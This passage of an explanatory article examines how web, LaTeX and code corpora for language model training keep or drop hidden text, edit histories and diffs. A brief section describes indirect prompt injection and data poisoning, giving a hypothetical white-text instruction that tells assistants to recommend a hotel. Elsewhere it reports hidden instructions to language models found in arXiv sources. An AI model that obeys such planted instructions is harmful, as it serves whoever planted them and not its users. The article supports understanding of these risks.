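# What language models learn from edit histories, diffs and hidden text in scraped data

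## What lies behind the visible text, and how is it scraped?

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They learn to do this in training, when a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the predictions fit a huge collection of existing text. Much of that text comes from web pages, and the rest from sources such as program code, books and scientific papers.

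Many scraped texts have a history that readers never see. An encyclopedia article may have gone through hundreds of versions, its editors may have argued for weeks over a single word, and its source file may contain notes or whole passages that a browser does not display. Software projects keep even fuller records, because programmers save each change with an explanation. Only some of this material ends up in training data. What a model can learn from it about editing and disagreement, and whether someone could use it to mislead a model, depends first on how pages are scraped and processed before training.

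### One sentence and its record

Take an invented article about a bridge. A reader sees two short sentences:

> The Ostrell Bridge is a road bridge over the River Venn. It opened in 1932.

Behind them is a source file in wikitext, the simple markup language that Wikipedia's editors use. There the second sentence is longer:

```
It opened in 1932.<!-- Do not change to 1931. That was the ceremony. See talk page. -->
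```

A source comment is a note in HTML (the language of web pages), LaTeX (a typesetting language for scientific papers), wikitext or program source that the software neither displays nor executes. In HTML, the note sits between opening and closing marks. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Improve the design of the visible anchor for hidden HTML comments*, a request on the site where Wikipedia's developers track their work, reproduces a comment from the article on the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001. To stop editors from "correcting" 2001 to 2002, the comment explains that federal laws take their date from the final legislative action. The editor who added it reported that the error had basically stopped.

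An earlier version of the bridge article had the other date: "It opened in 1931." The wiki still has that version in its revision history, which stores all earlier versions of a document in order. According to Wikipedia's *Help:Page history*, the history lists each edit's date and time, the editor's username or IP address, and the edit summary, a short note on what the editor did. That help page had gone through more than 500 changes in about ten years.

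Comparing the two versions produces a diff, a record of the difference that shows removed and added lines with some unchanged lines around them:

```
  The Ostrell Bridge is a road bridge over the River Venn.
- It opened in 1931.
+ It opened in 1932.<!-- Do not change to 1931. That was the ceremony. See talk page. -->
```

The minus sign marks the removed line, and the plus sign marks the added one. The diff compares the source files, so it includes the source comment, which readers of the article would not see.

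The reasons are on the talk page, where a wiki article's editors discuss its content. One editor points to a plaque on the east tower that gives the year as 1931. Another replies that the plaque commemorates the ribbon-cutting that November, and that the county's road register records the first vehicles crossing the following March. They settle on 1932 and agree to leave a note in the article's source for the next person who has seen the plaque.

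### Before, about and within

The bridge's record contains three kinds of material: earlier text (the 1931 version), text about the final version (the talk-page argument and the edit summary), and text hidden inside the final version (the source comment). A diff is harder to classify because it shows the old wording next to the new.

From here on, "hidden text" means text that is present in a page or source file but that an ordinary reader of the displayed result does not see. The revision history and the talk page do not count, because any reader can open them with a click.

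Code projects have the same kinds of material under other names. A commit is one saved change to a project, with a message describing it. A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of commits into the project, together with the discussion and review it receives. The current code therefore has earlier versions, messages and reviews about it, and programmers' notes inside it.

The word "comment" is ambiguous in this literature. A source comment sits inside the file and never appears on the page. A reader comment is a visible message that a visitor leaves under an article or post. A commit message is neither, because it is part of the record of a change, not part of the changed file. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) mentions "comments" among the content that one popular text-extraction program tries to capture, referring to reader comments. Mistaking these for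 source comments would lead to the wrong conclusion about what ends up in training data.

Writers and web designers have many ways to conceal text within a page:

- Source comments: the browser skips whatever stands between the comment marks.
- Metadata: descriptive fields, such as a page's summary for search engines or a PDF's keywords, travel with the file but stay out of the displayed text.
- CSS that suppresses display: a rule in CSS, the language that controls a page's appearance, takes a passage out of view.
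- Matching colours: the letters have the colour of the background, typically white on white.
- Tiny type: the letters are a pixel high or smaller.
- Invisible Unicode characters: Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some with no visible shape, and a writer can encode a message in them.

Most hidden text has an innocent purpose. Designers hide a menu until the visitor clicks on it, or add labels that only a blind person's screen reader will read aloud. How the text is hidden affects how easily a scraper can remove it. A source comment is formally separate from the page's text, so a program can drop it with a simple rule. White letters on a white background are ordinary text with an unusual style, so a program that ignores styling can't distinguish them from black ones.

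### From the web server to the corpus

A website's own software may remove a source comment before anyone scrapes the page. Wikipedia runs on MediaWiki, which has two parsers, programs that convert wikitext into HTML. MediaWiki's *comments.txt*, a file of software tests, gives the correct output of each parser for the same input. When a comment appears between the words "hi" and "ho", the older parser outputs only the two words, while the newer one, Parsoid, keeps the comment in the HTML. In a note in Wikimedia's *Code Coverage*, a programmer also writes that the older parser strips comments.

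Wikimedia is now moving readers to the newer parser a few wikis at a time. The batch in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Parsoid Read Views to deploy ~2026-06-25* included the French and Turkish Wikipedias. Unless some later step strips comments, the note about the Ostrell Bridge would appear only in copies of the page made after such a switch, even if nobody had edited the article in between.

A crawler copies pages by visiting web addresses and saving what the servers return. The most important public crawl for language models comes from Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit founded in 2007 that gives its archive away. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation study based partly on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, describes an organisation that curates as little as possible. It leaves hate speech in, for example, because some researchers want to study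 it. Model builders therefore filter the archive before they train on it. The archive covers only part of the web. The crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, and it does not take complete copies of particular sites.

The bridge article, its talk page, its old versions and its diffs all have separate web addresses, so a crawler can save the article without saving the argument about it. Old versions can still get into the archive because Common Crawl returns to the same addresses. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from a two-week crawl. About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new, and earlier crawls had visited the other 1.4 billion or so. If one crawl saved the bridge article before the correction and another saved it afterwards, the archive holds both dates, in two unconnected records.

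Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes the file formats in which the organisation publishes each crawl. WARC files hold the HTML as the server sent it, along with the request and response headers. This HTML still includes source comments, styling rules and white-on-white text, except where the crawler has cut off a very long page. The cutoff was 1 MiB (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since. WAT files hold metadata such as links and server responses. WET files hold plain text extracted from the body of each page.

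In the August 2026 crawl, the compressed WARC files, which hold the raw capture, came to 84.78 TiB (a TiB is about 1.1 trillion bytes). The WET files, which hold the extracted plain text, came to 5.84 TiB, or about 7% as much. Most of the difference is presumably unneeded markup and scripts, but most hidden text is also either lost or kept during this extraction. In *WARC to WET transformation (HTML to plain text)*, a reply on Common Crawl's mailing list, Sebastian conceded that the extraction used for the WET files "is not perfect" and that better tools existed.

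Corpus builders can use the WET text as it is or run their own extractor, a program that turns a web page's HTML into plain text, on the WARC files. NVIDIA's *Common Crawl*, a manual page for its Curator toolkit, lists the steps for working from WARC files: list their addresses, download them, pull out and decode the individual records, then extract the text. Li and colleagues report that the well-known corpora C4, RedPajama and Dolma used WET files, while FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC each used a different extractor. FineWeb used trafilatura, which relies on hand-written rules and tries to keep varied content such as lists and tables. DCLM used resiliparse, which applies simple rules about HTML tags and is very fast. Nemotron-CC used jusText, which splits a page into blocks and discards those that look like boilerplate, based on their length, share of links and share of common words such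 as "the".

After extraction, a language filter predicts the language of each page and keeps those in the wanted languages. A quality filter then scores the remaining pages, often with a small classifier trained on examples of good and bad pages, and can discard most of them. The DCLM recipe, for example, keeps roughly the top 11%. Deduplication then removes repeated pages, including "fuzzy" duplicates that differ in only a few words.

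Filters work on the extractor's output, so the choice of extractor can affect which pages end up in a corpus, as well as which parts of each page. Li and colleagues ran all three extractors on the same raw pages, then applied the DCLM filtering and deduplication to each result. Only 39% of the surviving pages survived under more than one extractor. In one setup, the final text came to 193 billion tokens with resiliparse and 124 billion with jusText.

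Deduplication is especially likely to remove revisions. The 1931 and 1932 versions of the bridge article are almost the same text, so a fuzzy deduplicator that compares them will usually discard one, which may be the corrected version. A builder who deduplicates each crawl separately may keep both, but still as separate documents.

Last, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number.

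### What next-token prediction can pick up

These sequences of numbers are the material for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of text. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

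Here $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, given the tokens before it. Suppose "1932" is a single token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.2 after "It opened in", that position adds 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.8, it adds 0.22.

Baack calls the result "essentially a massive token prediction machine", and builders train it further before release. Many add mid-training, which continues next-token training on smaller, selected data such as code changes. After that, builders use post-training to make the model act as an assistant, tuning it on example answers and by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs.

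The formula implies that a model can learn only from text that remains after cleaning. If the extractor drops a source comment, the model can't learn to predict its tokens or use them as context for predicting later ones. An experiment by Li and colleagues on visible tables shows how much this can matter. They extracted pages with data tables in three ways, trained 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures that were one-fifth table pages, and tested them on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. The model trained on resiliparse's output scored 11.9%. The model trained on the output of jusText, which generally removes tables, scored 1.6%, hardly better than the 1.1% scored by a model with no table pages in its mixture. Trafilatura keeps tables but can lose the contents of their cells, and its model scored 3.7%. This suggests that partly preserved content may help a model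 little more than content that was removed. The percentages can't be assumed to apply to hidden text, but the mechanism is the same.

The formula also limits what a model can learn about changes. Suppose the two versions of the bridge article enter training equally often, as separate documents. Their wording is identical up to the year, so the loss contains both $-\log p(1931)$ and $-\log p(1932)$ after the same words. The model minimizes their sum by giving each year a probability of one half. Neither document indicates that one date corrects the other.

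A diff puts both versions in the same context, the stretch of tokens that the model takes into account at once. When the model predicts "1932", the removed line with "1931" is already among the preceding tokens, and training favours whatever helps to get from the old wording to the new. A talk page can do something similar in prose, since the editors name both years and argue about them. The same reasoning motivates retry data, training text in which a correction immediately follows a wrong step. Sharing a context only makes it possible to learn the change. How well models actually learn it has to be tested experimentally, and the results depend partly on how builders lay out the old version, the new version and the explanation.

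Web text can also reach a model without any training. An assistant that searches the web reads pages while composing an answer, through whatever extraction tool its makers have built in. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which someone places an instruction in a page or document so that a model reading it will follow that instruction instead of the user's. In data poisoning, someone places text where a crawler will collect it for training, in order to change how the trained model behaves. An instruction in white text on the bridge page for assistants to recommend a certain hotel would be an injection, and it would have to get through one extraction tool once. A false opening date planted on hundreds of pages before a crawl would be poisoning. It would have to get through extraction, filtering and deduplication, and then still shift the probabilities of a model trained on trillions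 of other tokens.

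## How much hidden text survives data cleaning?

How much hidden text survives depends mostly on how it was hidden and what kind of files were collected. Extractors almost always drop source comments from crawled web pages. Text hidden only by styling is more likely to survive, because a program that doesn't render the page has few ways to detect it. Code corpora keep nearly everything, since they store files as programmers wrote them. Most of the evidence comes from documentation and program code. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the web's hidden text reaches training.

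### How extractors pick out text

An extractor first parses the HTML into a tree. Each tag, such as a paragraph or table, becomes an element, and the words inside it become text nodes. A source comment becomes a comment node, while a sentence in white letters becomes an ordinary text node. An image's alt text, which screen readers read aloud, is stored in an attribute of the image's tag and is left out of the output unless the extractor specifically fetches it.

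The styling that hides text is often in a separate file. A page may assign a paragraph to a class with a meaningless name, while a stylesheet elsewhere holds the rule that hides everything in that class. To find out that the paragraph is invisible, a program has to fetch the stylesheet and apply it, as a browser does. DOM Distiller, an extractor developed for Chrome, uses the applied styles to skip hidden elements. Go domdistiller, a version for servers, dropped this check because it would have required running a full browser in the background.

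Resiliparse, which the DCLM corpus's builders used, works from the HTML alone and has two modes. According to its *HTML2Text* manual page, the basic mode outputs the visible text nodes in the page's body and skips scripts, style rules and a few other elements that are generally invisible. The main-content mode also removes navigation, sidebars, footers, some advertisements and any invisible elements it can detect without rendering the page. In principle, it can detect an instruction such as `display:none` in an element's own tag, but not in a separate stylesheet. DCLM's builders used the main-content mode, which is also the default in NVIDIA's data toolkit, according to the toolkit's reference page *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse*.

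A sample page in the manual suggests that such detection can also remove visible text. The page has a heading, "foo", followed by a link with the attribute `aria-hidden`, which makes screen readers skip the link but leaves it on the screen. The basic mode outputs "foo Link" and the main-content mode only "foo". If the attribute triggered the deletion, the extractor wrongly treated visible text as hidden.

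Resiliparse's documentation is inconsistent about alt text. The manual says it is included by default, and the sample output contains an image's description. The reference page for *HTML2Text* says it is off by default, as does NVIDIA's toolkit. Perhaps the default changed between versions. If so, two builders who both report using Resiliparse may have unknowingly treated alt text differently. The reference page clearly says that comment nodes are excluded. Its "comments" setting refers to reader comments, which matter for the poisoning experiments discussed later.

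jusText, the extractor behind Nemotron-CC, deletes some material by type and then classifies the rest. The program notes in justext, a version of jusText in the programming language Rust, record the original's settings. It removes scripts, source comments, style rules, embedded objects, form controls and the whole head of the page, where the title and the description for search engines are. Only what remains goes through the block-by-block test for boilerplate. Masaryk University, where jusText's author developed it as doctoral work, describes the result as the removal of most text that does not form grammatical sentences, such as menus, advertisements, tables and short notes.

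None of these steps checks whether a block is visible. When a program sets lxml_html_clean, the cleaning library that jusText relies on, to remove styles, it also strips style attributes by default. This would remove the instruction that hid the text but keep the text itself. jusText would probably still remove a hidden menu label because it is short, but would probably keep a well-written hidden paragraph, which has the length and common words that jusText uses to identify real content.

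FineWeb's builders used Trafilatura, which applies its own rules and uses jusText and another extractor as fallbacks. Its main extractor first deletes unwanted sections using a list of discard rules, then deletes blocks that consist mostly of links. It processes what is left by tag, handling paragraphs, lists, quotations, code and tables, and leaves out HTML comments. It keeps alt text only if the user asks for images. The discard rules determine whether a passage with `display:none` survives. Text colour and size are lost because the extractor deletes all of a paragraph's attributes as soon as it reaches the paragraph.

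None of the three extractors has a documented test for white letters or tiny type, so both probably pass as ordinary text. Invisible Unicode characters probably pass too, because they are inside the text nodes. Only a later step that cleans individual characters would catch them.

Metadata usually stays out of the running text. Trafilatura, for example, stores the title, author and date in separate fields. However, its reference page *Core functions* describes a simpler "baseline" function that can take its text from a page's JSON metadata, a machine-readable block that many publishers include for search engines. This block often repeats the visible article, but a publisher could put different text there without readers of the page noticing.

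It is harder to tell how much hidden text survives in the WET files, Common Crawl's ready-made plain text. They contain only text from the page's body, which presumably excludes source comments and the page's head, but Common Crawl does not document any check for hidden elements. Li and colleagues explain that newer corpora switched to other extractors to remove more boilerplate. Hidden menus and pop-up notices make up much of a modern page's boilerplate, so older corpora built on WET text, such as C4, probably contain more text hidden by styling than newer ones.

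### Which pages get through

A hidden passage reaches the corpus only if the page around it survives the filters, which depends heavily on the extractor. When Li and colleagues compared the three extractors, 61% of the surviving pages survived in only one extractor's version, though the study did not test hidden text. Part of the difference is systematic, since a single extractor accounted for at least 60% of the surviving pages in 26.7% of web domains with at least 50 such pages.

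The researchers then built a union of the extractors' output, keeping one version of every page that survived under any of them. In their largest setup, Resiliparse alone yielded 386 billion tokens, and the union yielded up to 565 billion with the same quality filter, about 46% more. They reached the 71% gain in the paper's summary only by relaxing the filter for two of the three extractors, from the top 11% of pages to the top 15%. Some of the added text was near-duplicate, and a second round of deduplication removed 7 to 8% of the tokens, leaving a gain of up to 58%.

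| Data for the 7-billion-parameter model | Tokens available | Standard language tests | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse, top 11% | 386 billion | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| Resiliparse, top 18% | 650 billion | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| Largest union | 662 billion | 47.6 | 50.8 |

The union didn't lower scores on the standard tests, but it lowered the MMLU score by about two points. Relaxing Resiliparse's own filter to get a similar amount of text led to a drop of more than five points. Each result comes from a single training run, and in a smaller setup, repeated runs of the same recipe differed by a point or two on the standard tests.

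Builders who are short of text have a good reason to adopt the method. Li and colleagues simulated a shortage by giving small models only a quarter of the smallest pool of pages. Models trained on the Resiliparse data had to make 15 passes over it and scored 30.8, while those trained on the largest unions made about nine passes and scored 33.5. A union would also give hidden text more chances to reach the training data, because a page that fails the filter in one extractor's version gets two more attempts, and the version that passes may be the one that contains the hidden text. The effect would depend on which version the builder prefers. In one variant, the researchers used jusText's text only for pages that had failed in both other versions.

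Visible code is a useful comparison because it shows what happens to material that an extractor handles badly. The researchers collected web pages with genuine code blocks, mixed them into the last 200 billion tokens of a model's training, and tested the model on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, in five programming languages. The average score was 25.0% with Resiliparse's version of the pages, 24.0% with Trafilatura's and 21.4% with jusText's. Without any of these pages, it was 22.5%, higher than with jusText's version. In models trained from scratch, leaving the pages out gave the best score, but it was only a few tenths of a point higher than with Trafilatura's version.

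jusText often drops code blocks, probably because code contains few common words. Trafilatura keeps some of them but can merge lines and remove indentation. That matters for source comments in program code, which are visible when a tutorial displays the code. In many languages such a comment ends where the line ends. Once the lines have merged, a model can't tell where the programmer's note stops and the program resumes.

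A better choice of text extractor can improve a model's ability to answer questions about tables. DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model answered 5.0% of the questions in WikiTableQuestions correctly. When the researchers repeated the last phase of its training with pages containing data tables, as extracted by Resiliparse, the score rose to 22.4%, compared with 29.3% for Meta's Llama-3-8B.

Some newer extractors replace the hand-written rules with a trained model. Li and colleagues left these out because they are harder to run on billions of pages, but mention promising results with one, neuscraper, for language models of up to 410 million parameters. MinerU-HTML, released in 2025, uses a language model of about 0.6 billion parameters to label each block of a page as main content or not. Nemotron-CC-Math instead converts mathematical pages to text with Lynx, a text-only browser, and uses the language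 model Phi-4 to clean up the result.

These methods may not remove more hidden text. A model that receives the HTML can learn that `display:none` suggests text should be removed, but it still can't see rules in a separate stylesheet. Lynx ignores most styling, so it would presumably print text hidden by making it white along with everything else. Using language models for cleaning also introduces a new weakness, because a hidden instruction could in principle influence the model doing the cleaning.

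### Comments in scientific papers

arXiv, the largest server for scientific preprints, asks authors for the LaTeX source of their papers and publishes it along with the PDF. Compiling the source into a PDF removes the comments. A corpus built from PDFs therefore has none, although white text on a white page remains ordinary text in the PDF file. A builder who starts from the source has to remove the comments separately.

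There are a great many of them. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Secrets in the arXiv*, examined all 2.7 million submissions with source files up to the end of 2025, which is 93% of the papers on the server. They looked for four ways in which LaTeX hides text, all of which appear in this invented file:

```
\newcommand{\note}[1]{}
\begin{document}
The effect appears in every sample. % true for four of five
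\note{Rerun the fifth before we submit.}
\iffalse
An earlier draft claimed a larger effect.
\fi
\end{document}
Reviewer 2 will ask about the fifth sample.
```

The PDF would contain only "The effect appears in every sample." The percent sign makes LaTeX ignore the rest of the line, and a `comment` environment does the same for a whole passage. The `\note` command discards the text in its braces because the first line defines the command as empty. The text between `\iffalse` and `\fi` is in a branch that never runs. LaTeX ignores the last line because it comes after the end of the document.

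Pennekamp and colleagues parsed the files into syntax trees instead of searching for patterns, and they describe their counts as lower bounds. They found 644 million comments across 95% of the submissions. Many came with journal templates, so the researchers excluded every comment that appeared in more than two submissions. The papers' own authors presumably wrote most of the remaining 114 million comments, which appeared in 75% of the submissions.

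The researchers had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, sort the comments into six categories. On 500 hand-labelled comments, it scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It classified 44% of the comments as academic text (deleted paragraphs, alternative wordings and earlier versions of arguments), 30% as LaTeX markup, 9.1% as notes on the bibliography, 7.9% as conversation among co-authors and about 1% as to-do notes.

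Nearly half of this material is thus a fragmentary revision history, without dates or any record of which version replaced which. The researchers found deleted arguments that conflict with the published paper, and to-do notes about weaknesses that the paper does not mention. They also found 74 submissions that included a complete repository from Git, the standard program for recording changes to files. In nine submissions, the commented-out text contained instructions to language models, perhaps left over from attempts to influence peer review.

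Two smaller audits appeared at about the same time. Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, used language models to search paper sources for security leaks. Apruzzese and Fass, in *X-raying the arXiv*, studied uploaded files that the papers did not need. Pennekamp and colleagues counted 12 million such files. These files matter to corpus builders because a program that collects every LaTeX file in a submission, not just those that make up the paper, may include abandoned drafts as ordinary text.

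Dataset builders who document how they process LaTeX generally try to remove the comments. *LLaMA* (Touvron et al., 2023) reports deleting comments from the source files, along with the bibliography and everything before the first section. It also reports replacing author-defined commands with their definitions. For *The Pile*, Gao et al. (2021) converted papers to Markdown with pandoc, which discards ordinary comments.

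How much hidden text cleaning removes depends on the method. In the audit by Pennekamp and colleagues, 70% of the comments began with a percent sign, 15% were in comment environments, and 8.8% were arguments that a command discards. A rule that only deletes text after percent signs would miss about a quarter of the comments. Discarded arguments are especially easy to mishandle. If a builder cuts off the start of the invented file, which defines `\note`, but leaves the command in the text, nothing marks "Rerun the fifth before we submit" as hidden any more.

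The researchers tested several existing cleaning programs, including pandoc, on a set of small test files, and none handled every case. Google's arxiv_latex_cleaner, which arXiv recommends and some AI researchers use to prepare data, left thousands of comments behind when they ran it on real papers. Programs that search for patterns can also delete too much. For example, they may treat a percent sign in displayed program code as the start of a comment and delete everything after it.

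In May 2025 the researchers uploaded a paper with web addresses planted in several places as bait. By the time they wrote up their results, only the addresses that appear in the PDF had received visits. Apparently no one was following links from source files on a large scale. The comments could still be in somebody's training corpus, since training on a file does not require visiting its links.

### Code files keep their comments

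Builders of code datasets have good reason to keep comments. A comment explains the code next to it, and a coding assistant needs to learn from such pairs. Each HumanEval task, for example, gives the model a function's name and a plain-language description, and the model has to write the code. A corpus without comments would contain far fewer descriptions paired with code. Builders therefore select whole files and leave their contents mostly unchanged.

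*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter for HTML files from code repositories. A file passes only if it has 100 or more characters of visible text and this text accounts for 20% or more of its length. The source files that pass enter the corpus with any comments, alt text, metadata and `display:none` elements still in them.

A hidden passage can be long enough that this filter removes the file containing it. Suppose an HTML file has 2,000 characters, of which 500 are visible. The visible share is 25%, so the file passes. Adding a source comment of 1,000 characters lowers the share to about 17%, and the filter discards the whole file. With a 400-character comment, the share would stay just above the 20% cutoff, and the corpus would include the comment word for word.

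The same web page can reach a model in two forms, because many programmers keep a website's files in a public repository. The extractor drops source comments from the crawled page, but they stay in a code corpus that includes the repository. Code corpora are therefore a better place to start than web crawls when checking whether a model has seen a particular source comment.

### Routes into the corpus

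All of this describes open corpora and public tools. Companies with leading closed models do not disclose which extractors they run, whether they render pages, or how they clean LaTeX, so their methods may be the same as those of the open projects or better. In the table, "documented" means a manual, program code or a builder's own report describes the behaviour, and "inferred" means the behaviour follows from how the tools work.

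| Route | What probably happens to the hidden text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Source comment in a crawled page | Resiliparse and jusText drop it. Trafilatura and the WET extraction almost certainly do too. | Documented for the first two, inferred for the others |
| Element with `display:none` in a crawled page | Resiliparse's main-content mode drops what it can detect in the HTML. jusText and the WET extraction probably keep longer passages. With Trafilatura, the outcome depends on its discard rules. | Documented for Resiliparse, inferred for jusText and WET |
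| White letters, tiny type or invisible characters in a crawled page | They pass as ordinary text. | Inferred |
| Alt text in a crawled page | It gets in only if the builder's settings include it. jusText drops it. | Documented for Resiliparse and Trafilatura, inferred for jusText |
| JSON metadata in a crawled page | Trafilatura's baseline function can use it as the page's text. | Documented; how often this happens is unknown |
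| Paper as a PDF | Compilation removes the comments. White text stays. | Documented for comments, inferred for white text |
| Paper as LaTeX source | Builders remove most comments. Discarded arguments and other unusual forms may remain. | Removal documented for LLaMA, remainder inferred |
| Program and HTML files in a code corpus | Comments and hidden elements stay in every file that passes the filters. | Filter documented for StarCoder 2, survival inferred |
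| Any of these at a closed laboratory | Unknown | Not disclosed |

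## How do edit histories become training text?

Someone usually has to rebuild edit histories, because a crawler or a standard download collects documents as they stand on one day, without their earlier changes. Deduplication then removes most of the older versions that get in some other way. For program code, several corpus builders have gone back to the records and written the changes out as training text. Their formats differ in what the model is given first and what it then has to produce. Wikipedia's complete history is also public, but none of the corpora described here uses it.

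### Wikipedia's current pages and its full history

Model builders don't have to crawl Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind it, offers the whole site in large downloadable files called dumps. Wikipedia's *Database download* describes the main ones for the English edition:

- `pages-articles` has the current version of each article, without talk pages or user pages. It takes up over 19 GB compressed and over 86 GB expanded.
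- `pages-meta-current` has the current version of every page, including talk pages.
- `pages-meta-history` has every version of every page and expands to several terabytes.

The help page recommends the first with the words "this is probably what you want", and builders of training data have mostly agreed.

That choice leaves out most versions of Wikipedia's pages. According to Wikipedia's page about its own size, the English edition had 63.4 million pages in June 2025, of which 7 million were articles, and the average page had 20.4 revisions. That makes about 1.3 billion versions, and even a dump with the current version of every page omits about 95% of them.

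The dumps also contain metadata, including time stamps and edit summaries, according to *Data dumps/FAQ*, a help page for dump users. Even a dump of only current versions therefore includes the summary of each page's latest edit. For the Ostrell Bridge, it might read "1932 per county road register". But the dump lacks the earlier version with 1931, so a builder can't reconstruct the change.

In January 2026 Wikimedia decided to replace the two larger dumps, `pages-meta-current` and `pages-meta-history`. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), two new monthly exports replace them, one of current content and one of the full history, while `pages-articles` stays. Wikimedia's download page now directs users to the new exports. Anyone can still get the full history, so a builder who leaves it out does so by choice.

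Model builders have rarely trained on parts of Wikipedia other than its articles. In *Wikipedia's political bias*, a research review in the Wikipedia community's newspaper, Clayoquot and Bayer note that training has often used only articles from the English edition, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. For example, for StarCoder 2, a family of open models for code, Lozhkov and colleagues took about 6 billion tokens of English Wikipedia articles from a dump of 20 March 2023, after removing links and templates.

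Two newer corpora include more. The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text released in June 2025, contains the pages and talk pages of eight English-language Wikimedia wikis. Common Corpus, from the French company PleIAs, covers Wikipedia and Wikisource in several languages and starts from HTML dumps, which contain the text as readers see it. Both corpora contain the wikis as they stood at one time, as does the structured Wikipedia dataset from Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service.

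Clayoquot and Bayer report that the Common Pile's builders repeated the Wikimedia text six times when training their own models because they valued it highly. Training on that mixture would repeat the current version of the bridge article six times and leave out the version with 1931.

### What deduplication does to revisions

Suppose a builder did take the full history and made each version a separate document. Most of the versions would probably not survive deduplication. The procedure that Lozhkov and colleagues used on code shows why. It cuts each file into overlapping runs of five tokens, called 5-grams, and compares the sets of runs from two files by their Jaccard similarity:

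$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The numerator counts the 5-grams that appear in both files, and the denominator counts those that appear in at least one. Comparing every pair of files in a large corpus would take too long, so a method called MinHash estimates the similarity from short fingerprints and groups files whose fingerprints match. The researchers set the similarity threshold at 0.7 and kept one file from each group.

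Applied to words, the same rule would remove one version of even the short bridge article. Its two sentences have 15 words and therefore 11 five-word runs. Only the last run contains the year, so the two versions share 10 of 12 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.83. In a 500-word article, correcting one word in the middle changes five runs and leaves a similarity of 0.98. It would take about 18 scattered one-word corrections to push the similarity below 0.7. The rule thus keeps large rewrites but removes small corrections, which are the clearest examples of correction.

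Lozhkov and colleagues deduplicated their source code but not their Wikipedia text. Old versions of code turn up in forks, which are copies of a project that other people develop separately. Among near-identical files, they preferred the one from the repository with more stars (a kind of bookmark on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code) and more forks, and used the latest commit date to break ties. This tends to keep a popular project's current file over old copies elsewhere, but it can also keep an outdated file from a popular repository over a corrected one from an obscure repository.

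Some builders add a second test, which compares web pages by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes using this test to remove pages generated from templates, which MinHash had missed. It would probably also catch two versions of an article that share a subject but little wording.

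### The accidental history in repeated crawls

When versions of a page from different Common Crawl captures survive deduplication, they provide a poor record of its edit history. Crawls aren't timed to edits, so ten edits between two captures appear as one change. Builders normally shuffle their documents and train on the text without its capture date, so a model may be trained on the corrected version before the faulty one.

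Repetition does add information about how long a version stayed online, because a crawler captures longer-lived versions more often. Suppose a crawler visited the bridge article once a month for two years and found 1931 on the first two visits and 1932 on the other 22. If every capture entered training, the loss would be lowest when the model gave 1932 a probability of 22 in 24, or about 92%. The model would then give the right year a higher probability without having learned that anyone corrected it. If the error had stayed online for 22 months and the correction for two, training would favor the wrong year just as strongly.

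A full revision history would instead count each version once, so a vandal's version that lasted a minute would count as much as one that stood for a year. The corpus reports discussed here give no figures on how many successive versions survive from repeated crawls.

### Source code without its past

Code archives keep edit histories, but dataset builders usually discard them. Software Heritage, a nonprofit that archives source code, stores each project's files together with the commits that changed them. For StarCoder 2's main code dataset, Lozhkov and colleagues took only the files as they stood at the latest commit on each GitHub project's main branch. The training data for their largest model included 775 billion tokens of this code, which contained programmers' notes and commented-out fragments but no record of how any file had changed.

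The changes came from a separate 19.5-billion-token dataset of pull requests, about 2% of the distinct text for that model. Whoever builds such a dataset has to decide how to write a change as a sequence of tokens.

### One bug fix in four formats

A website might split search results into pages, using a function in its file `paging.py` to calculate how many pages to offer. The function divides the number of results by the number per page, drops the remainder and adds one. For 25 results at 10 per page, it correctly returns 3. For 20 results, it also returns 3, so the third page is blank.

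What a model learns from the fix depends partly on a loss mask, which tells the training program which tokens count. It adds a factor $m_t$ to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The model learns to output the tokens where $m_t$ is 1, and the rest serve only as context for later tokens. Ordinary pretraining has no mask, so the model learns to output every token, including the code that the fix deletes.

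**A before-and-after pair with a commit message** contains both versions in full:

```
BEFORE
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page + 1

MESSAGE
Fix blank last page when the results fill every page

AFTER
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return max(1, (items + per_page - 1) // per_page)
```

The new line rounds up, and `max` ensures there is always at least one page. A builder can mask everything above the new function, so that the model learns to write the new code from the old code and the message but isn't trained to output the deleted line. Without a mask, the model also learns to write the faulty function and to guess the message from it. If the message were moved to the end, the model would have to describe a finished change.

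This format wastes a lot of training on copying. In a file of 300 lines with one correction, 299 lines of the new version repeat the old one. Some datasets avoid this by working with single functions. One is FixJS, which has about 300,000 before-and-after pairs of JavaScript functions (Donato, Mariani and colleagues, 2026, *PR4Code*).

**A unified diff** shows only the surroundings of the change:

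```
--- a/paging.py
+++ b/paging.py
@@ -2,7 +2,7 @@
 # Pages are numbered from 1.
 
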